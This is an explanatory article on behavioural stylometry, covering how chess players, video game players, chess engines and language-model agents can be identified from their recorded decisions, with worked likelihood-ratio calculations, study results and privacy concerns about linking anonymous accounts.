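# Identifying an Agent from Its Decisions Alone

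## What a record of decisions can reveal about who made them

Identifying an agent from its decisions means working out which person, program or AI model made a series of choices from the choices alone, such as the moves of a chess game, the clicks on a web page or the edits to a code repository. The problem belongs to stylometry, the measurement of individual style, which scholars have long applied to disputed texts and engineers to handwriting and voices. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended it to chess players in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* and called it behavioural stylometry. Language models that choose tools and commands as they carry out tasks now leave the same kind of record, and researchers have begun to search these records for signs of the underlying model.

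Suppose a strong anonymous account appears on a chess site, and onlookers suspect that it belongs to one of two well-known players, Ana or Boris. Each player has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. In some middlegame position, for example, Ana might play a certain bishop move 60% of the time, push a pawn 30% of the time and retreat a knight 10% of the time. The onlookers cannot observe these policies directly. They have a trace, the ordered record of positions and moves from the anonymous account's games, and reference traces from the games that Ana and Boris played under their own names.

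The onlookers can use the trace for attribution, which means naming which of several candidates produced it, or for verification, which means answering yes or no to a single claim, such as that the account is Ana's. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) gives the corresponding definitions for written texts and distinguishes closed sets, where the true author is always among the candidates, from open sets, where the author may be none of them. If the account must belong to Ana or Boris, the onlookers can pick the better match, however poor it is, but if it could belong to a third player, they need some way to reject both.

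Speaker recognition, from which McIlroy-Young and colleagues borrowed much of their method, has a standard way to handle recordings that may come from someone not enrolled in the system. *Experiments on Open-Set Speaker Identification with Discriminatively Trained Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the system first picks the enrolled speaker whose model fits the recording best, then compares that fit with the fit of a background model of speakers in general. It returns "unknown" if the advantage falls below a threshold. An open set therefore adds a verification step to attribution, which many studies leave out. According to *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026), most work on the authorship of source code assigns every program to one programmer from a known list. High accuracy in these studies may be partly due to that restriction.

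### What counts as the agent

The candidates in the chess example are people, and even one person does not always play the same way. Ana may play differently with three minutes on the clock than with two hours. When the player is a program, the candidate could be the program in general, one numbered version of it, or one version with a particular time limit.

With a language model, there are even more candidates for the agent behind the decisions. One is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. But weights do nothing until a harness, the software around the model, assembles its input, gives it tools and carries out its actions. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that the model, the harness and the computation allowed at run time jointly determine behaviour. They built five versions of one agent that differed only in memory: no memory, the full history,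 the last six records, the six most relevant records, or summaries of past events. How closely the agent's choices resembled human ones varied with both the version and the task.

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) define an agent as one model plus one harness, so reference traces from the same model in a different harness are, strictly, traces of another agent. They combined 12 models with 12 harnesses and mapped the 144 resulting agents by the probability each assigned to recorded actions from a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The direction of greatest variation separated the models, and the harnesses produced smaller shifts around each model. This suggests that a model may be identifiable whatever its harness, but all 12 harnesses were variants of one design, and a very different harness might move the agent further.

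### The likelihood ratio

Write A(m | h) for the probability that Ana's policy gives to move m after the history h, meaning everything that has happened in the game so far, and B(m | h) for Boris. Write E(r | h, m) for the probability that the opponent then replies with r. The opponent is part of the environment, the term for whatever responds to the agent. If Ana is behind the account, the probability of the whole trace is

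P(trace | Ana) = P(start) × A(m₁ | h₁) × E(r₁ | h₁, m₁) × A(m₂ | h₂) × E(r₂ | h₂, m₂) × …

For Boris the expression is the same with B in place of A. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the trace is if Ana made the moves. The starting position and all the opponent's replies appear in both expressions and cancel:

P(trace | Ana) / P(trace | Boris) = [A(m₁ | h₁) / B(m₁ | h₁)] × [A(m₂ | h₂) / B(m₂ | h₂)] × …

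When we compare how likely different agents are to have produced a record, the environment's probabilities cancel, leaving only the probabilities of each agent's own actions. An observer therefore doesn't need to know how the opponent, the web page or the code repository works. This result is old and general. The same cancellation appears in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is about inferring goals from behaviour, and Fujikawa and colleagues note it for language-model agents.

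According to *InterQ-RL* (2026), the E terms cancel only if the two policies share the same task distribution, environment and rules of interaction. If Boris's regular opponents recognise him and prepare against him, they reply differently than they would to Ana, and the terms no longer cancel. If Ana plays only at night, the time of a game is also evidence, but it doesn't come from her decisions. Even when the terms cancel, the opponent's replies matter indirectly, because each one becomes part of the history on which the next move depends.

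Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each decision adds its own evidence. In the position above, Ana plays the bishop move with probability 0.6, the pawn push with 0.3 and the knight retreat with 0.1. Suppose Boris plays them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The bishop move then triples the odds that the player is Ana rather than Boris, which is ln 3 = 1.10 nats of evidence. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits, the unit for base 2. The knight retreat gives 1.61 nats of evidence against her. The pawn push gives no evidence because both play it equally often, and the same is true of any forced recapture that every competent player would make.

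Averaging these contributions over Ana's own choices gives 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.50 nats. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of Ana's policy from Boris's in that position:

KL(A‖B) = Σ A(m) × ln [A(m) / B(m)], summed over the possible moves m.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one decision gives on average for Ana over Boris when Ana is the player. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, as with a perfect imitator, in which case no number of games could distinguish them. It is infinite if Ana sometimes plays a move that Boris never would, since one such move rules him out. The divergence is not symmetric, so it has to be calculated separately for the case where Boris is the player, when the average evidence in his favour is 0.58 nats. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when there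 are only two fully specified candidates, no test of the same record catches more true cases at the same rate of false alarms than one that compares the total evidence with a threshold.

Over a whole trace, the expected evidence is the sum of the KL divergences at the positions Ana reaches. Fujikawa and colleagues stress that this holds without assuming that decisions are independent, because each term is conditioned on the preceding history.

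Sometimes a symmetric measure is handier, especially for comparing how often two agents use each type of action. The Jensen–Shannon divergence first forms the average M of the two distributions and then takes the mean of their KL divergences from it:

JS(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M), where M = ½ (A + B).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two agents' distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they have no action in common. For Ana and Boris in the example, it is 0.18 bits. Some studies report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, so figures from different papers are not always on the same scale.

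Fujikawa and colleagues applied the likelihood calculation to eight language models whose weights anyone can download. Each model worked through the same 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The researchers then computed the probability that each model assigned to every recorded action, its own and the others'. In all 28 pairs of models, the average evidence favored the model that had acted, whichever of the two it was.

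That calculation needs the candidates' probabilities, which are unavailable for people and for commercial models whose interfaces don't return them. Investigators then have to estimate the policy from reference traces. Cao and colleagues did this for people in general. For each of 25 psychological tasks, they trained a small neural network on the choices of more than 500 participants, then used the probability it gave to an AI agent's choices as a score of how humanlike those choices were. McIlroy-Young and colleagues don't use probabilities. They turn each player's games into a point in a mathematical space where games by the same player lie close together.

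Systematic errors in the estimates add up over decisions just as evidence does, so a longer trace does not remove them. Fujikawa and colleagues tested a substitute for the full calculation that takes less computation. Every model scores the same fixed set of traces, and the distance between two models' lists of scores serves as the estimate of the evidence. The substitute ranked the 28 pairs of models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.95), but it overstated the evidence by a median factor of 7.5. Such an estimate may be good enough to name the nearest candidate, but it is not good enough to state odds.

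### How many decisions it takes

Agreement between chess engines, the programs that calculate moves, makes a convenient worked example, because it reduces each decision to a yes or a no. Assume that unrelated engines choose the same move in 35% of test positions and close relatives, such as two versions of one program, in 65%. An investigator gives an unknown engine and a reference engine the same positions and counts the matches. Each match multiplies the odds that the two are related by 65/35, or 1.86, and each mismatch multiplies them by 35/65, or 0.54. If they are in fact related, the average evidence per position is

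0.65 × ln (65/35) + 0.35 × ln (35/65) ≈ 0.19 nats.

Odds of 1,000 to 1 require ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of evidence, which takes about 37 positions. The number of positions needed rises steeply as the agreement rates predicted by the two hypotheses get closer. Distinguishing 60% agreement from 55% takes about 1,360 positions, because each one provides only 0.005 nats.

These calculations assume even prior odds, which is often wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The chess study had 2,844 candidate players. If each is equally likely beforehand, the odds against any particular one are 2,843 to 1, and it takes log₂ 2,843, about 11.5 bits or 8.0 nats, to bring that player to even odds. In an open set, where the true player may not be on the list, more evidence is needed. If the chance that the list includes the true player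 is 50%, each candidate requires about one more bit. The last column below adds the 8.0 nats for a closed pool of 2,844 to the 6.9 nats needed to go from even odds to 1,000 to 1.

| Agreement if the candidate is the right one | Agreement if it is not | Nats per position | Positions for 1,000 to 1, from even odds | Positions for 1,000 to 1, from a pool of 2,844 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 0.186 | 37 | 80 |
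| 65% | 55% | 0.021 | 335 | 720 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.005 | 1,360 | 2,920 |

The number of positions needed to identify an agent grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from two candidates to thousands roughly doubles the positions needed, whereas having two closely related candidates in the pool can multiply them by more than thirty.

These figures are averages. In the first row, 37 positions yield a mean of 6.9 nats with a standard deviation of about 3.6, so a test of that length will fall short of 1,000 to 1 odds about half the time. Reaching those odds 95% of the time takes roughly 85 positions.

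The figures also treat positions as independent. That is reasonable if each position comes from a different game, but it overstates the evidence if they come from the same game. Successive positions in a game closely resemble each other, so a shared preference for, say, closed positions would produce a run of matches that should count as one piece of evidence. In their error analysis, Fujikawa and colleagues count each whole trace, not each step in it, as one independent sample.

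### Style, skill and situation

Two agents' decisions can differ measurably for reasons that have little to do with individual style, such as skill. A master and a beginner are easy to tell apart, but the same differences separate thousands of other masters from thousands of other beginners. Comparing agents of equal strength avoids this problem. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited the candidates to players with nearly the same rating and still identified more than nine in ten.

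Different AI agents may also look alike, because strong models may converge on the shortest way of doing a task. Fujikawa and colleagues ran 100 open-weight models in the same harness to see whether they differed in anything besides performance. Google's Gemma 4 31B and ten comparison models all succeeded at one household task. Four of the five models nearest to Gemma on the researchers' map took the same short route, while three of the five closest to it in size took longer ones.

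They then compared how similar action sequences were between a model and its five nearest neighbours with how similar they were between an average pair of models. In ALFWorld, the neighbours were more alike by 0.88 standard deviations. This gap fell to 0.61 after they controlled for success rate and model size, and to 0.31 when they also allowed only neighbours from other model families. This is decent evidence of style in one environment. In the three other environments they tried, the remaining gap was weak, and on some measures it vanished or changed sign. They ran each model only once per task, so they could not compare these gaps with the variation between runs of a single model.

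Agents with the same policy can also look different if they meet different mixes of situations. Two chess players might both move a knight 20% of the time in open positions and 50% of the time in closed ones. If one gets open positions in 80% of cases and the other in 20%, their overall knight frequencies will be 26% and 44%. Someone who compares only these frequencies would mistake this for a difference of taste, and after about a hundred moves would have apparent odds of 1,000 to 1 between two players who decide identically. Those odds would point to the wrong player once the first player met a series of closed positions. The likelihood ratio avoids this error because it compares the candidates' probabilities within each position. Jensen–Shannon divergence between action frequencies avoids it only if the agents faced the same tasks.

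Presenting every candidate with the same recorded situations is the obvious control, but it limits what the test can detect. Cao and colleagues point out that replaying a person's history to a model tests the model only in the states that the person reached. The history may show the model choosing option A when it would almost certainly have chosen B, and since each trial returns it to the recorded path, it never faces the consequences of its own choices. Fujikawa and colleagues face the same limit, because they cannot detect differences between policies in situations that don't appear in the reference traces. The mix of situations can also reflect the agent's own preferences. A player who likes sharp openings will get sharp positions, so controlling for the positions discards some of the player's style along with the noise.

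Memorised routines are harder to classify. Chess players study a few openings in depth and repeat them, and observers often try to identify a strong anonymous account by its first moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues regard openings as recalled patterns more than fresh decisions, so they ran their main test from move 15 onwards. Accuracy was 86% without the openings and 98% with them. Code poses a similar problem. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* warns that high accuracy can come from reusable templates, or from the same task appearing in both the reference and test samples.

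A routine is formally part of an agent's policy, and it is good evidence of the agent's identity while it lasts. But Ana can change her openings in an afternoon, and a rival can copy them. A method that relies on them also reveals little about how she decides in positions she has never seen.

### The scores that studies report

The simplest score for attribution is accuracy, the share of traces for which the method identifies the right candidate. Studies that rank candidates by similarity call this precision at 1. Accuracy means little without the number of candidates, since random guessing gets 50% with two candidates and 0.04% with 2,844. Ranking studies may also report recall at K, which usually means the share of cases where the right candidate is among the top K.

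Accuracy can mislead when some candidates supply many more traces than others. Macro F1 corrects for this by giving every candidate equal weight. For each candidate, precision is the share of traces assigned to it that really belong to it, and recall is the share of its traces that the method correctly assigned. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all candidates. Suppose one of ten models produced 910 of 1,000 traces and the other nine produced 10 each. A method that always picks the common model has an accuracy of 91% but a macro F1 of about 0.10.

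Verification needs different scores, because the answer depends on the threshold for "yes". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true match scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *AuthBench* (2026), a benchmark for written authorship, lists it among the usual scores for verification, along with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

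AUROC does not depend on prior odds, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be wrong most of the times it reports a match. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of true matches and wrongly accepts 1% of false ones. If it is run against all 2,844 chess players to find the one behind the anonymous account, it will probably flag the right player, along with about 28 others.

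## Recognising a chess player from the moves

Onlookers who suspect that an anonymous account is Ana's don't have her policy, but they may well have a few hundred of her games. In a study of behavioural stylometry first presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether 100 games are enough to pick one player out of thousands.

The same group had already taken a more direct approach in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020). They started with a neural network that predicts human moves and retrained a separate copy on each of 400 players' games. To identify who played a set of games, they ran all 400 copies on it and chose the player whose copy predicted the most moves correctly. Given every move from 100 games, this method picked the right player 98.3% of the time. But each copy needs thousands of games by its player,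 and every copy must be run on every unknown set, which rules the method out for identifying all the players on a chess site. The 2021 study used a single network instead.

### From board positions to a player's vector

The single network turns one player's moves in one game into a vector, a list of 512 numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. It is trained to make the arrows for Ana's games point in roughly one direction and the arrows for Boris's games in another.

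A convolutional network, the type that image-recognition software uses to find local patterns, condenses each move into 320 numbers. It receives the board positions just before and just after the move, which together show the situation and the player's choice. Each position is encoded as twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each of the six kinds of piece on each side, so one grid marks the squares that hold white pawns and another those that hold black knights. Ten more grids hold facts such as castling rights and whose turn it is, making 34 in total.

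The summaries of all the player's moves, each with a code for its place in the game, then go into a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The transformer can relate any move to any other. The network averages the transformer's outputs and condenses them to 512 numbers, called the game vector. The system identified 86% of players correctly with the transformer and 78% with an older kind of sequence network in its place.

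The researchers average a player's game vectors to get a player vector. To identify someone, they compute one player vector from the unknown games and one from each candidate's reference games, then choose the candidate whose vector makes the smallest angle with the unknown player's. Adding a candidate requires a set of reference games but no further training.

The training method comes from speaker verification. Each training step uses a batch of 40 players with 20 games each, and a random run of 32 moves from each game. For each game vector y and each player k in the batch, the method computes a score

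S(k) = w × cos(y, cₖ) + b,

where cₖ is the average of player k's game vectors in the batch. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The numbers w and b are adjustable, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues started them at 10 and −5. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = −S(true player) + ln Σ exp S(k), summed over the 40 players.

This is the negative logarithm of a probability, which is exp S(k) for the true player divided by the sum of exp S(k) over all players in the batch. The constant b adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels. Suppose a batch held only Ana and Boris, and one of Ana's games had a cosine of 0.8 with her average and 0.5 with his. The scores would be 3 and 0, the probability 0.95 and the loss 0.05. With 39 rivals at 0.5 instead of one, the probability would drop to 0.34 and the loss would rise to 1.08.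 Training can lower the loss by drawing Ana's games closer together or by pushing the rivals' games away from hers.

When the method compares a game with the average of its player's games, it leaves that game out of the average to prevent a trivial solution. Otherwise, every game would resemble the average partly because the average included it.

This loss does not use a fixed list of players. The network learns to arrange games by player, and in principle it can place players who were not in its training data.

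### How often the method named the right player

McIlroy-Young and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its games. They took blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes, from people with average ratings between 1000 and 2000 and at least 1,000 games. They trained the network on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players. For the tests they drew 100 reference games and 100 query games per player. No game appeared in more than one of the training, reference and query sets. They kept some players out of training entirely.

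The main test began at move 15 to exclude memorised openings. For comparison, the researchers built a simple baseline without learning. It takes five consecutive moves from each game, records which square each piece left and which it reached, and averages these records over the player's games. When the test includes whole games, the five moves are the player's opening.

| Players to identify | Candidates | Moves used | Baseline | Network |
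|---|---|---|---|---|
| 578 amateurs not used in training | 2,844 | from move 15 | 24% | 86% |
| 578 amateurs not used in training | 2,844 | whole game | 93% | 98% |
| All amateurs with 5,000 games or more | 9,465 | from move 15 | 17% | 74% |
| All amateurs with 1,000 games or more | 41,184 | from move 15 | 8% | 54% |
| 408 high-ranked players not used in training | 2,157 | from move 15 | 4% | 31% |
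| 408 high-ranked players not used in training | 2,157 | whole game | 65% | 55% |

The network identified players who were not in its training data about as accurately as players who were, at 86.0% and 85.3% respectively. This is good evidence that it had learned how chess players differ in general and had not just memorised the 16,181 players it trained on. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of games and levelled off at around 50 reference and 50 query games.

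The pool of 41,184 candidates was fourteen times larger than the pool of 2,844, which raises the evidence needed by nearly four bits, and it included people who had played far less. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess models that play in the manner of particular grandmasters, attributes the fall to 54% to the less active players, whose habits are less settled. The 2021 tests do not separate the two causes. Even so, 54% is far above the success rate of random guessing, which is about one in 41,000.

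The high-ranked players came from the leaderboards of Lichess and Chess.com and include some of the best in the world. The network had trained only on amateurs, so it may not have learned to tell strong players apart. Or strong players may be more alike, because they more often find the same good move. To test this, the researchers trained a second network on 1,813 high-ranked players and no amateurs. It named 11% correctly, compared with 31% for the first network. The researchers took this as a sign that strong players are harder to distinguish. They may be right, but a network trained on only 400 amateurs also did badly, and both networks may have had too few people to learn from.

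On whole games by high-ranked players, a baseline that tallied their first moves identified them more accurately than the transformer, 65% to 55%.

### Strength, openings and the positions players reach

To check that the network was not just sorting players by strength, McIlroy-Young and colleagues split the amateurs into bands 100 rating points wide and had it pick out each player from among those in the same band, again from move 15. It correctly identified 92.5% of the 522 players rated in the 1900s and 92.6% of the 487 in the 1800s. In the lower bands, its accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 100%.

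Those pools are smaller than 2,844, which makes the task easier, so the percentages are less impressive than they look. As a rough comparison, the network scored 99.3% in another test with 232 candidates and no stated limit on rating, 98.8% on the 162 players in the 1500s, and 97.6% on the 297 in the 1600s. Removing differences in strength therefore seems to lower accuracy by a point or two at most. The vectors do roughly reflect strength, since adding thousands of amateurs to the high-ranked pool barely changed the accuracy there (30.8% before, 30.1% after), and the network seldom mistook a master for an amateur.

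Opening habits are harder to dismiss. Three further results from the same study are evidence against attributing the table's increase from 86% to 98% to openings and the rest to middlegame decisions.

The main network was trained on runs of moves from anywhere in the game, including the opening. Another network, trained only on moves from move 15 onwards, named 39.0% of the 232 players, against 99.3% for the main network on the same task. Somehow the main network used what it had learned about openings to recognise players from positions after the opening.

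A map of the high-ranked players' vectors helps explain how this recognition works. The researchers computed the vectors using only the moves from move 15 onwards, then coloured each point by the player's preferred first move. Players with the same preferred first move clustered together. The opening determines which pawns have left the board and where the others stand, and these effects last for dozens of moves, so someone who sees a game only from move 15 can often tell how it began.

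The most direct test split each player's games as White into those that began with e4, the king's pawn advance, and those that began with d4, the queen's pawn advance. The network's average vectors for a player's two sets were, on average, 0.27 apart in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), which is about as far as a player's vector typically is from another person's.

Much of the 86% may therefore reflect the positions that players steer into rather than their choices once there. The earlier method, with one network per player, gives a partial check. It scores every candidate on the same positions, so a candidate's network can score highest only by predicting the choices better. From move 15 onwards it named 55% of the 400 players correctly, where guessing would get 0.25% and the vector method got 95%. This is decent evidence of individual habits in the choices themselves, but it isn't clean,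 because a network trained on Ana's games will also predict other people's moves a little better in the kinds of position she likes.

Mistakes seem to be especially revealing. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* repeated its test using only blunders, meaning moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Blunders made up about 35% of all moves, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. The gain is only two or three people among 400 players, but using about a third of the moves identified players as accurately as using every move. Good moves are often ones that many players would find, while mistakes vary more from person to person.

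Results are poor for top players. *Mixture of Masters* tried to tell apart ten of the world's best, with an average rating of about 2,800, using a network that takes images of the board as input and 1,000 training games from each player. The right grandmaster was among the network's top three guesses 68% of the time (30% by chance) and among its top five 80% of the time (50% by chance). According to the paper, this is because leading players share a large body of theory and agree on the right answer in many positions.

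Chess experts are more confident than these numbers warrant. The same paper reports a survey of 50 people, most of them connected with an international university tournament in Bologna. Four in five agreed that one can recognise professionals by their moves. When asked what makes a player recognisable, 88% chose a leaning towards attack or defence and 60% chose the opening repertoire. But when they had to assign a style to each of the ten grandmasters, they largely agreed on only four.

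### Larger pools and a second method

The best-supported follow-up, *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025), combines the two earlier approaches. The researchers took a network that predicts human moves and trained it on 244 million Lichess games by 47,864 players. They then froze it and added 32 small sets of extra weights shared by all players. Each player has a style vector of 256 numbers that sets how strongly each set of extra weights acts. With Ana's style vector, the network predicts Ana's moves and can also play in her manner.

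To identify an unknown player, the researchers adjust a new style vector, keeping everything else fixed, until the network predicts that player's games as well as it can. Then they look for the stored vector that points in the most similar direction. This method fits the vector to the player's choice in each position, rather than training it to separate people as the 2021 loss did.

Given 100 query games from each of the 400 players in the group's first study, this method identified 99.8% of them, compared with 99.5% for the 2021 network and 98.0% for the one-network-per-player method. With 30 query games each, it identified 98.8%, compared with 94.0% for one network per player. For their main result, Omi and colleagues matched query games from 10,000 players against all 47,864 stored vectors, and the correct player ranked first 94.4% of the time.

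That figure is much higher than the 54% among 41,184 players in the 2021 study, but the conditions differed. Omi and colleagues used whole games, openings included, and had fitted the stored vectors to all of each player's training games. Half the players in their data had more than about 3,500 games, whereas the 2021 tests allowed 100 reference games per candidate. The test on players who were new to the network is a fairer comparison. In that test, a version whose shared weights came from only 400 players reached 87.6% among 10,000 newcomers, with 100 reference games for each. The 2021 network, when trained on the same 400 people, had reached 79.1% with 2,844 candidates.

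The researchers also split the games of 50 players into portions with different dates, opponents and sessions, and fitted a style vector to each portion. Vectors from the same player were far more alike than vectors from different players, which supports a stable individual style. Omi and colleagues caution, however, that most work on chess, including their own, treats a player as unchanging, when style may well vary with the opponent, the opening and the phase of the game.

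Their results do not confirm the 2021 study fully independently, because one of the authors, Siddhartha Sen, worked on both. Outsiders have had trouble repeating the 2021 study. Its authors warned that they might withhold the model and the full training code on ethical grounds, and *Mixture of Masters* reports that neither the code nor the weights were available and that contacting the authors was unsuccessful.

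In the bachelor's thesis *A Few-Shot Embedding Learning Approach*, August rebuilt the network from its published description and added clock information, such as how long each move took. This version correctly identified 84% of 105,110 Lichess players with opening moves included, but only 0.2% without the clock information. Since the original did far better with no clock data, something probably went wrong in training the rebuilt network, and August calls the finding inconclusive. The 84% should also be treated with caution, because accuracy fell to 21% when August blanked out the time left on the opponent's clock, which is not a decision by the player. Still, thinking time is an obvious clue that the moves leave out, and several experts in the Bologna survey mentioned it unprompted.

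### Go and video games

Go players can be identified from their openings too. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (2024) describes a method that identified the correct player out of 200 with 91.5% accuracy. It used only the first ten moves of each game, with 100 query games and 25 reference games per candidate.

Video game records differ from chess records because the player acts many times a second and the record includes hand movements. Omi and colleagues applied their method to Rocket League, a game of football played with cars, where the network had to predict steering, throttle, jumps and other controls. Given 100 five-minute games from each of 1,000 players, it picked the right player from 2,000 candidates 86.7% of the time.

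Much shorter samples are enough when the record includes every keystroke. Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *PlayerEmbed*, recorded the keys, mouse buttons and cursor of players in DDraceNetwork, a free platform game with a grappling hook, 50 times a second. Their network turns 20 seconds of play into a vector of 128 numbers and compares it with each candidate's average vector, much as in the chess study. No session supplied both training and test data.

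From two minutes of play, the network correctly identified 95.0% of the 1,000 players in its training data. It also identified 87.9% of 1,000 players who were not in that data, choosing from all 2,000. From 20 seconds of play, the figures were 79.0% and 62.1%. Standard classifiers using hand-made statistics of the same inputs identified at most 39% of the 1,000 training players, even from two minutes of play.

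Schneider and colleagues also varied the number of people in training. A network trained on 100 people identified 64% of new players from two minutes of play, and one trained on 1,000 identified 88%. Accuracy on players from the training set fell from almost 100% to 95%, partly because there were more of them to tell apart. A network apparently needs to train on many people to learn what distinguishes people in general, so the failure of the chess network trained on 1,813 strong players is weak evidence about how alike strong players are.

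When the researchers plotted the vectors, most players formed one large cloud, but four groups of 20 to 30 people stood apart. The members of each group shared a modification to the game's software, and two groups appeared to be using cheat programs. The vectors therefore reflect the player's software as well as the player. Someone who changed their settings might look like a new person, and two people with the same unusual settings might look alike.

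It is also debatable whether such work identifies people by their decisions. *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in Counter-Strike 2, a team shooting game, using software that compares two recorded matches and scores how likely it is that the same person played in both. Removing all the features for tactics and context, such as when a player buys weapons, lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 among amateurs. Removing aim, movement and firing habits lowered it from 0.916 to 0.738. That is still well above chance, so choices of position, timing and purchase help identify a player, but physical habits help much more. Chess moves contain no trace of those habits, which makes 86% from move 15 onwards more remarkable than a similar figure from a shooting game.

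### Linking anonymous accounts

McIlroy-Young and colleagues discuss the harm their method could do. Keen players often have several accounts, on one site or on several, and may want to keep one separate, perhaps to try out new ideas or to hide when they are online. Someone could use player vectors to link the accounts. The researchers think most people would be surprised at how few games this takes, and they add that people with little power in society often depend most on anonymity. Their greater worry is that the approach would carry over to other records of behaviour, such as driving or mobile phone movements, where exposure does more damage. They defend the research by arguing that classifiers of this kind are easy to build from public data, so it is better to measure the risk first in a fairly harmless domain.

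The experiments give this argument less support than the headline accuracy suggests, because they never linked two accounts. The query games and the reference games were random samples from a single account, so they shared the same years, the same opening repertoire and presumably the same mood. If someone created a second account to practise an unfamiliar defence, its games would differ in their openings, which the network relies on most. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest changing openings as a countermeasure and cite the e4 and d4 result as evidence, though they regret that this puts the effort on the person who wants privacy.

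The test also used a closed set of candidates, whereas the owner of a real anonymous account may have no other account, and the method would still return the nearest name. The people with most reason to hide, such as professionals preparing for a tournament, were the hardest to identify from their middlegames. They were fairly easy to identify from their openings, but a careful professional would change those.

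The concern remains despite these limits. An investigator who already suspects one person only has to check whether the moves match that person's, rather than search through thousands of players. They can also combine a shortlist with other clues, such as the hours at which both accounts are active.

Game companies can legitimately use the same capability to detect players who share accounts or pay stronger players to raise their ranking. Zhang built the Counter-Strike software for that purpose, and the study comes closer to the real problem than the chess work does. The people in the test had played no part in training. Zhang asked members of an amateur players' club whether anyone else had used their accounts, and confirmed 107 people this way. On pairs of matches, the AUROC was 0.926 for these amateurs and 0.956 for a separate set of professionals. Comparing a match with ten earlier ones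 from the same account raised the amateur figure to 0.982. Simple results such as kills and damage gave only 0.572 among the amateurs, which is close to guessing, so differences in skill do not explain the software's accuracy.

Players' habits change over time, however. Among the amateurs, the AUROC was 0.985 for two matches on the same day, 0.927 for matches 8 to 30 days apart and 0.894 for matches more than 90 days apart. The same-day figure may be partly due to players using the same computer and mouse settings in a single sitting. The chess studies drew reference and query games at random from years of play, so almost every query game had reference games from about the same time. As a result, their accuracy is probably higher than an investigator would get with only old games for comparison.

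## Telling chess engines apart by the moves they choose

A chess engine will choose a move in any position, so an investigator can compare two engines without collecting their old games. Between 2010 and 2012, Don Dailey, a programmer of the engine Komodo, built a simple test that does this. His program, Sim03, gave each engine the same 8,238 positions and recorded the move it chose in each. He measured the similarity of two engines as the percentage of positions in which they chose the same move. Because the positions were fixed, differences in openings and opponents could not distort the comparison, as they can with human players.

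Dailey explained the tool in *Similarity Detector Available*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess. He took the idea from two tournaments. In one, a modified version of the open-source engine Crafty was doing suspiciously well, so Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, compared its moves with Crafty's and found that too many matched. In the other, the programmer John Stanback noticed a similar overlap with his own engine just by following the games online.

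An engine's evaluation function scores a position, traditionally by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Its search looks ahead through possible moves and replies and applies the evaluation to the positions it reaches. Dailey found that the match rate depended mostly on the evaluation. Switching off one of Komodo's main search techniques hardly changed its match rates, and giving an engine ten times as long to think did not make it look like a different engine. The closest matches to Stockfish 1.9, a leading open-source engine, were versions 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, although Stockfish had become much stronger over those versions.

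Search does have some effect, however. Ed Schröder, a veteran engine programmer, wrote a successor to Sim03 called Simex and ran it with thinking times from a tenth of a second to two and a half seconds. According to Rebel, Schröder's website, engines chose the same moves more often when given more time. The engine Ethereal matched three others slightly more than 60% of the time at two and a half seconds, but not at shorter thinking times. Because computers were also getting faster, the original test was slowly becoming worse at telling engines apart.

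In 2019 Schröder therefore limited every engine to looking one move ahead. At that setting, an engine tries each legal move, scores the resulting position and picks the move with the best score. Most engines still follow a series of captures to its end, but the choice depends almost entirely on the evaluation. The test also takes only minutes per engine. Schröder and Chris Whittington, another chess programmer, ran it on 135 engines and compared all of the roughly 9,000 pairs.

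### Relatives and strangers

According to Rebel, engines with no known connection chose the same move in about 30 to 40% of positions. Many programs had 35 to 40% agreement with every other program Schröder tested. This suggests, according to the report, that a typical test position offers about three sensible moves.

This baseline applies only to that test. Adam Hair, who tests chess engines, had used Dailey's original tool with normal search, giving weaker engines more time so that all played at about the same strength. In *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections*, he compared all 666 pairs of 37 engines that were not especially alike. On average, a pair chose the same move in 45.7% of positions, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

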